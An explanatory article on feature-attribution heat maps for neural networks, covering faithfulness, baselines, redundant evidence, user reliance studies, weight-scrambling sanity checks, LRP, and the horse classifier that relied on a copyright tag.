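# Highlighting the evidence behind a neural network's answer, and when the highlights can be trusted

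## What a highlight claims about a model

Many tools explain a neural network's answer by marking the parts of the input that mattered most to it. They colour pixels on an X-ray, shade words in a text, or rank the fields on a loan application. These markings are called highlights (or heat maps, when they are on an image), and researchers call the methods that produce them feature attribution. Such tools are in demand because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down a rule that a person could read afterwards. Most highlighting methods are therefore post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to a model that was not designed to explain itself.

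These methods treat the network as a function. Its input consists of parts, such as pixels, table columns or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Its output is a single number, the model score, for the answer being explained. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of the class it chose, or the logit, a raw value that the network converts into that probability. The class stays fixed throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies. If a network labels a photograph "ladybug" and then labels it "newt" when half the picture is covered, the model score is the score for "ladybug" both times.

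An explanation is either a list of attribution scores, one for each part of the input, or a selected set of parts without scores. Software often creates the set by keeping the few parts with the highest scores. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows the heat maps that nine popular methods produce for one photograph of a bird, and the maps differ a good deal. The paper infers that some of the methods must be wrong if only one correct attribution exists. That assumption is doubtful, because the methods may measure different things.

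### Faithful and plausible

A highlight is faithful if it accurately shows what the model relied on, and plausible if it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two, and invented an example to show the difference. In it, a heat map marks random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they get better results by accepting more of the right answers and doubting more of the wrong ones. Yet the maps contain no information about the classifier's reasoning, because the marked words and punctuation are chosen at random.

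The case is artificial, since a tool that could detect the classifier's errors could just report them to the user. But the argument only needs a correlation between how good the maps look and how often the model is right. Any such correlation will help users, whether or not the maps are faithful, so users' results don't measure faithfulness. Their opinions of the maps don't measure it either, because anyone who could see that a map was accurate would already understand the model and not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge might take a heat map to be the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful map may be the worst case there.

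They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will go wrong on some input. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

### Taking parts away

One direct way to check a highlight against the model is ablation: removing or replacing part of the input and measuring how the model's score changes. A network needs a value in every input position, so a removed pixel must be replaced with something that represents missing information. This replacement is called the baseline, and it can be, for example, a black or blurred image, a mask token, or the average of each table column.

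The choice of baseline changes the result. With a black baseline, replacing the black pixels of a beetle changes nothing, so they get no credit however much the network relies on them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advised users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits they used all zeros, the value of the background. For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who reports a heat map should report its assumptions too. They also warn that a high score for income on a loan form does not by itself establish how the prediction would change if the applicant's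 income changed, since other columns might change with it.

Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attribution scores add up to the model's score for the input minus its score for the baseline. If a photograph scores 0.9 for "bird" and the baseline, a black image, scores 0.1, the attribution scores must sum to 0.8. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfies completeness. So do Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part over every possible order. Completeness doesn't determine how a method should divide the total among the parts.

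### "What mattered?" is several questions

Shanklin and colleagues point out that one reader may take a set of marked pixels to mean that the answer depends on those pixels, while another may take it to mean that those pixels are enough for the answer. If the highlight is a list of scores, a reader can also take each one as a prediction of how far the model's score would fall if that part were removed. Faithfulness tests that assume different readings can rank the same two highlights in opposite orders.

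The gap between the readings is large in practice. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, searched for small sets of pixels that determine the output of three image classifiers, replacing removed pixels with zeros. On average, about 4% of an image was enough for the network to give the same label. Sets that also reproduced the original confidence, and whose removal changed the label, took up about 53%. Either set could be a fair answer to the question of which pixels mattered.

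Saying that some pixels are "enough" for a label can also be a weak claim. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels gave the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. The label won because every other class scored even lower. In another photograph, a small set of pixels on a blank background was enough for "ladybug", but restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph was again labeled "ladybug". So pixels that suffice on a blank background may not suffice when more of the picture is visible.

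### Redundant evidence

A function with two inputs is enough to show where simple methods break down. Shrikumar and colleagues drew it as a tiny network:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

Let x1 = 1 mean that a bird's beak is visible and x2 = 1 mean that its wing is visible. The output is the model's score for "bird", which reaches its maximum of 1 when either feature is visible. The input to explain is (1, 1), where both are visible, and the baseline is (0, 0), where neither is.

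One way to score the inputs is by slope, the change in output for a tiny change in one input. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the ceiling, so a small change to either input has no effect and both slopes are 0. Ablation also gives each input 0, because the score stays at 1 without the beak, f(0, 1) = 1, and without the wing, f(1, 0) = 1. Yet removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the score came entirely from these two inputs. Both methods therefore violate completeness, which requires the credits to add up to 1.

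This is the problem of redundant evidence. The natural repair is to share the credit, half to each input, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values do exactly that here. The total is then correct, but an equal split is compatible with very different functions:

| Function | Score at (1, 1) | One input removed | Both removed | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
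| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x1 × x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |

From two equal bars on a chart, nobody can tell whether losing one input would cost nothing, half the score or all of it.

Real networks have spare evidence of this kind. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal regions that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of a classifier's original confidence. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each led the classifier to answer "goldfinch" with very high confidence. In their widest search, about 18% of the photographs had two or more such regions with no patch in common, and about 31% did if the regions could share one patch. A narrower search had found only 13% with separate regions, so the true share may well be higher than 18%.

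Later work found the same problem outside images. *TempShap*, a 2026 paper on forecasting, reports a test in which the inputs included two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time credited the pair with only about half of their combined contribution, because the remaining copy still carried the signal. The shortfall disappeared when the copies were only weakly correlated.

Prompts to language models often repeat instructions and include overlapping documents. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each passage only for the information it adds to all the others. Repeating a passage then cannot inflate its importance, which helps if someone is trying to manipulate the model by repetition. But two exact duplicates each get zero, just as the beak and the wing do under ablation. This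 conflicts with the paper's own example, in which two people give a traveller the same directions and the first is supposed to get the credit and the second almost none. The formula gives neither any credit. Zero is the correct measure of what each passage added, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

### From highlights to reliance

People usually see a highlight because they have to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance, which most of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", is following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may distrust a system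 and still have to use it.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is a poor measure. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts everything agrees with all of its correct advice and ends up 80% accurate without having judged a single case. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They computed two rates from the cases where person and AI at first disagreed:

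- Among cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the correct answer?
- Among cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person end with the correct answer?

A low first rate means under-reliance and a low second rate means over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants give a first answer before seeing the advice. Scoring still varies. Under an older scheme, a person counts as over-reliant if they were wrong from the start and the AI confirmed their answer, even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases.

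Even a perfectly faithful highlight may not improve either rate. It shows what the model relied on, but the user needs knowledge of the task to judge from that whether the answer is right. For example, a network may misclassify a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour. A faithful heat map will then mark the shadow, and a doctor may be reassured because the marked area seems a sensible place to look.

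Redundant evidence can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a network can detect a fracture either from the crack in the bone or from a stamp that one hospital puts on its emergency X-rays, and an X-ray shows both. A highlight on the stamp alone is faithful if it means "this was enough". But a doctor who sees it will probably reject the answer, even though the answer is correct and the crack alone would have supported it.

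In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Highlights raised the rate of switching to correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. People resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time without highlights and 69.5% with them, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers count the overall result as a benefit, because people who had merely become more agreeable would also have followed more wrong advice. That is reasonable, but the highlights only reduced under-reliance on the AI and did not help people catch its mistakes.

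A newer experiment, with explanations in ordinary sentences, is less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. In one analysis, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as a sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. An equal rise in agreement with both kinds of advice increases overall appropriate reliance whenever the AI is right more often than wrong.

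## Heat maps from gradients, tested on networks with scrambled weights

For most image classifiers, software can compute in one backward pass how the model's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. That response is the pixel's gradient, or slope, and several popular kinds of heat map show these gradients or values computed from them. In 2018 a team from Google and Berkeley tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. For two popular methods, the maps hardly changed when the team replaced all the network's learned weights with random numbers.

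### From slopes to pictures

Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed the simplest gradient heat map in 2013. If S(x) is the model's score for the image x, the attribution score of pixel i is the slope of S with respect to that pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a linear model such as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are the weights w₁ and w₂. In a deep network the slopes vary from image to image, and the maps look grainy.

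Researchers then looked for ways to clean the maps up. They judged the results by eye, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, because nobody knew what a correct map would look like. Three of their refinements use the same slopes:

- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value: xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. For the linear model this is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that pixel i adds to the score.
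- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this N times and averages the maps: (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ). Here E is any of the other methods and gₙ is the noise in copy n.
- Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline b, usually a black image, to the image x. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies by how far the pixel has moved: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

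The bird function from the previous section, min(1, x1 + x2), shows why the path matters. The function is flat at (1, 1), so both plain gradients are 0 there, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. SmoothGrad with modest noise also gives 0, because the noise is too small to bring x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1, where the function has a slope.

Integrated gradients starts at (0, 0) and passes through the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. Until α reaches ½ the function is still rising, with a slope of 1 for each input, and after that the slope is 0. The average slope is therefore ½. Each input has moved a distance of 1, so each gets a score of ½, and the two halves add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires. (Researchers have since proved limits on what such scores can reveal about a model.)

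Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most of these networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The ordinary backward pass sends a slope through a ReLU only if the unit's value was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the slope to be positive, and otherwise sends zero. The resulting maps are crisp, but they no longer show the slope of the model's score.

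Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called channels, and each channel responds to some learned pattern. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the response of channel k at row i and column j, and Z for the number of positions in a grid. Grad-CAM first averages the slopes over each grid to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the grids using those weights:

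aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map at (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ aₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Enlarging this grid to the size of the image produces a blurry map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Scrambling the weights reduces its answers to guesses, so a heat map that explains the trained network should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). They argued that a map that stays the same after the scrambling cannot help anyone find a fault in the model.

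They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and two kinds of small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In the cascading version of the test, they scrambled the layer nearest the output, made new maps, scrambled the next layer as well, and continued down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In the layer-by-layer version, they scrambled one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

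Four measures compared the maps from before and after the weights were scrambled. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the pixels rank by score. One kept the signs of the scores, so evidence for the answer and evidence against it counted as opposites, and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the directions of outlines. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

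The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were scrambled. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset, no matter how many layers had random weights. The layer-by-layer version of the test gave matching results.

The team also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. A guided backpropagation map made with the trained weights was virtually indistinguishable from one made with completely random weights. A radiologist persuaded by the first map would have had the same reason to believe the second, even though the network behind it had learned nothing.

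In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape stayed visible after several steps of scrambling. The absolute-value correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this similarity, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Suppose three pixels score 5, −3 and 0 before scrambling, and −5, 3 and 0 afterwards. A map that shows only magnitudes will look the same both times, even though the first pixel has changed from the strongest evidence for the answer to the strongest evidence against it.

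Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes if the test keeps the signs of the scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer is random. So the scores depend on the weights, but a person who sees only the scores' magnitudes may not be able to tell.

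### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorized the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A method cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels if its maps look the same for these networks and properly trained ones. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps would contain no information about the disease.

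The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were scrambled. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

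### Why an untrained network can draw a bird

A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heat maps and found them strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. People can easily accept the outline of a bird as the reason for the answer "bird", but an edge detector will produce that outline from any photograph of a bird.

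Part of the explanation is that gradient times input multiplies the slopes by the image's pixel values, as does integrated gradients when the baseline is black. The background pixels of an MNIST digit have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the slopes are, while the strokes get nonzero scores. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of slopes, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

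Convolution can produce outlines too. The team analysed a network with one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope at a pixel is then

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1, the w's are the nine filter weights, and each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. In a patch of even colour, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same slope. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the slope changes with it. The filter needs no training for this to happen. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may occur in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

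### How much a pass or a fail proves

Sarpong and Commey describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that drew new random dots for every network would pass, because its map would change completely after scrambling.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the problem also affects real methods. The part of SSIM that compares the pattern in two patches is

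(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. Noisy maps therefore look very sensitive to the weights. Slopes in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so the plain gradient gets some of its good result for a bad reason.

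Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the model's score backwards and divides it among each unit's inputs according to their contributions. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images, but the argument about SSIM doesn't depend on this test.

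They also argue that an accurate map should stay partly the same after scrambling. Cascading starts at the output, so in its early steps the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should get a low score before and after scrambling. Strong responses also tend to survive. If two equally large groups of units pass through random weights, and one group's values are at least ten times the other's, their theorem implies that when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total will exceed it at most about 3% of the time.

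The network's design can have the same effect. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, scrambling a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but object to using it to rank methods. They recommend using it only to check whether scrambling has any effect at all. This seems right, and it means that a correlation of 0.1 after scrambling is not a better result than one of 0.4. They add that scrambling from the input upwards might behave differently, because it destroys the strong responses first.

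The verdict also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of the digit, and for the trained one that map could be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe this as confounding: the choice of task determines both the trained network and the images used to test it. They propose averaging the effect of scrambling over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

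Σₜ [map(x; Mₜ) − map(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the untrained one.

They then built tasks in which the right map would differ from an outline of everything in the image. In one, a network had to classify the shape added to a picture of a digit, while a second network had to classify the digit. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, as the plain gradient did, because it marked the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for the random ones.

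The evidence is a set of example maps that must be judged by eye, and the debate is about the dangers of doing that. Still, the examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. The bone-age map would have misled a doctor even if the method works well on images of espressos. Yona and Greenfeld conclude, more pessimistically, that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test itself may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

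The choice of similarity measure can also determine the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant of LRP by scrambling the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. The maps were almost unchanged according to rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG (about 0.99), but had changed considerably according to SSIM (about 0.45 to 0.56).

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares networks' backward computations rather than their heat maps. It describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance distinguishes trained from scrambled networks even where their heat maps look alike. It could help a researcher find where a method loses information, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the heat map.

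### Vision transformers

Adebayo and colleagues tested networks without attention, but many current image models are vision transformers. These cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a token, and use attention to pass information between tokens.

Recent papers mostly report that maps for transformers change under scrambling. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that cascading scrambling destroyed its maps for DeiT, a small transformer. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that maps from Grad-ECLIP, another explanation method, changed visibly on the widely used transformer ViT-B/16. Both papers offer a few pictures as evidence.

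In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) measured how much heat maps for photographs of pets changed after they scrambled ten randomly chosen layers. Their score is one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so 0 means no change and 1 means no correlation. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-L/16 is a larger version of ViT-B/16.

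| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

All of these maps depend on the weights. Grad-CAM's lower figures don't make it the worst method, because its maps are smooth and noise raises this measure, just as it lowers SSIM.

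Cedro and Chlebus also checked whether the maps marked the animal. In each picture, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the animal covers and measured the share that fell on it. For the two transformers, the share was between 0.31 and 0.35 with all three methods. The animals cover about 30% of the average picture, so pixels picked at random would have scored about 0.30. Yet both transformers classified the photographs almost perfectly. The overlap score cannot show whether the maps miss what the networks relied on or the networks relied heavily on something other than the animal.

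Another problem with Grad-CAM was that its maps for both transformers barely changed when Cedro and Chlebus shuffled the input's pixels, with a distance that rounds to 0.000. A method can evidently pass the weight test even when its maps depend little on the image. The cause may be where they applied Grad-CAM. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from one extra token, the class token, and they took the map from a point after the last attention step. After that step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so their slopes are zero.

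*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) avoids the difficulty by changing the architecture. In this model, attention no longer passes information from one patch to another, although the network still merges neighbouring patches by averaging them as it goes deeper. The class token is a sum of separate contributions from the patches. Running the final classifier on each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the logit, without using gradients. The change lowers accuracy somewhat.

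### Training for smoother gradients

Another option is to keep the plain gradient and train the network so that its slopes are less erratic. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, begin with a one-layer model, S(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. If the input moves from x to x′, the change in the gradient map is at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ measures how quickly the slope of H changes. Less curvature therefore means steadier maps, at least in this simple case.

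The researchers tried two changes to training on convolutional networks. The first was adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. The second added a filter that blurs the network's internal grids. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the researchers added noise to the image, but the maps changed more relative to changes in the network's class scores. The filter reduced this side effect without removing it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their measure of this instability for the plain gradient rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training and was 2.54 with the filter.

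With both changes, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But the networks were much more robust to deliberately altered images on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues did not repeat the scrambled-weights test, so it is unknown whether the cleaner maps depend on the weights as much as the noisy ones did.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed the maps and rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for networks with both changes. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, and on both datasets the more trusted networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

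## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

In 2015 researchers in Berlin and Singapore noticed from a heat map that a well-regarded image classifier recognized some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Computer vision researchers had used the same photographs for years without noticing it. Other teams have since planted shortcuts in training data to test how reliably highlights expose them, with much more mixed results.

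### Passing the score backwards

The heat map came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. As LRP passes the model score back from the output to the pixels, the total stays the same at every layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here f(x) is the model score, j indexes the units of a hidden layer, p indexes the pixels, and each R is an attribution score (called "relevance" in LRP). This conservation rule amounts to completeness with a baseline whose model score is zero.

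The rule leaves open how to divide a unit's score among the units that feed into it. The simplest formula divides it in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit i has the value xᵢ and its connection to unit j has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose pixel x₁ lies on the copyright tag, pixel x₂ lies on the horse, and both have the value 1. They feed two hidden units, A = 3x₁ + x₂ = 4 and B = x₁ + x₂ = 2. The score for "horse" is A + ½B = 5.

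1. A contributed 4 to the score and B contributed 1, so A receives 4 and B receives 1.
2. Pixel 1 supplied three quarters of A, so it receives 3 of A's 4 points, and pixel 2 receives the remaining 1.
3. The pixels supplied equal parts of B, so each receives ½.

Pixel 1 gets 3½ and pixel 2 gets 1½, which add up to 5. Gradient times input gives the same values here and in any ReLU network without constant terms. Only when LRP uses other formulas does it differ from gradient times input.

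Researchers do use others, because the simple one breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If pixel 2 had a weight of −2.9 into A, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, which add up to 0.1. Pixel 1 would then receive 30 times A's score and pixel 2 would receive −29 times. One remedy is to move the denominator away from zero by adding a constant ε. With ε = 1, the multiples shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but 91% of A's score disappears on the way. Another remedy handles positive and negative contributions separately:

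Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of the contributions. If α − β = 1, as with α = 2 and β = 1, the total is preserved wherever a unit has both positive and negative contributions.

For the horse classifier, the researchers chose ε = 100. This breaks the conservation rule, but it gave the best results when they replaced the highest-scoring regions with noise and measured how far the model's score fell.

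### A tag in the corner

Bach (now publishing as Sebastian Lapuschkin), Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models in *Analyzing Classifiers*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of many small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

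The two models were about equally good at finding horses. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5%, and the network had 81.6%. Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. But the network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag.

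In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found copyright tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labeled a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they added the tag.

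These edits are better evidence than the heat map because they show the effect on the model's answer directly, without relying on LRP. But they only show it for individual pictures, and the tag cannot explain how the classifier recognized the other four fifths of the horses. Many of those photographs came from riding competitions, and in them the heat maps marked hurdles.

The same classifier recognized boats mainly by the water beneath them. Given a shipwreck on dry land, it labeled the image "aeroplane", whereas the network still responded to the outline of the wreck. The two models were only about six percentage points apart for boats on the standard test, so it was hard to tell from accuracy alone that the classifier relied on water.

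Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for different areas of the image, so it can easily exploit something that always appears in the same corner. Second, the network had learned from ImageNet's many pictures of animals, including zebras and sorrel horses, before it saw the tagged photographs. The second reason concerns the training data, so it doesn't show that neural networks in general avoid such shortcuts.

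### Sorting the heat maps

Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
4. Estimate from the links how many separate groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

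Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common way to do the third and fourth steps. The similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Pairs that are not near neighbours get 0. The similarities form a matrix S, and the software computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row sums of S. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so researchers look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

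SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The maps marked a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two, they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. This is the best example here of heat maps leading to an unsuspected shortcut, but the researchers had to compare many maps and then change the images.

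*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, so a person can look for clusters. The person still has to decide whether a cluster comes from a shortcut or a sensible way to recognize the object.

### Planting shortcuts on purpose

Heat maps revealed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag, but this one success doesn't show how many shortcuts they miss. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained such models and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little.

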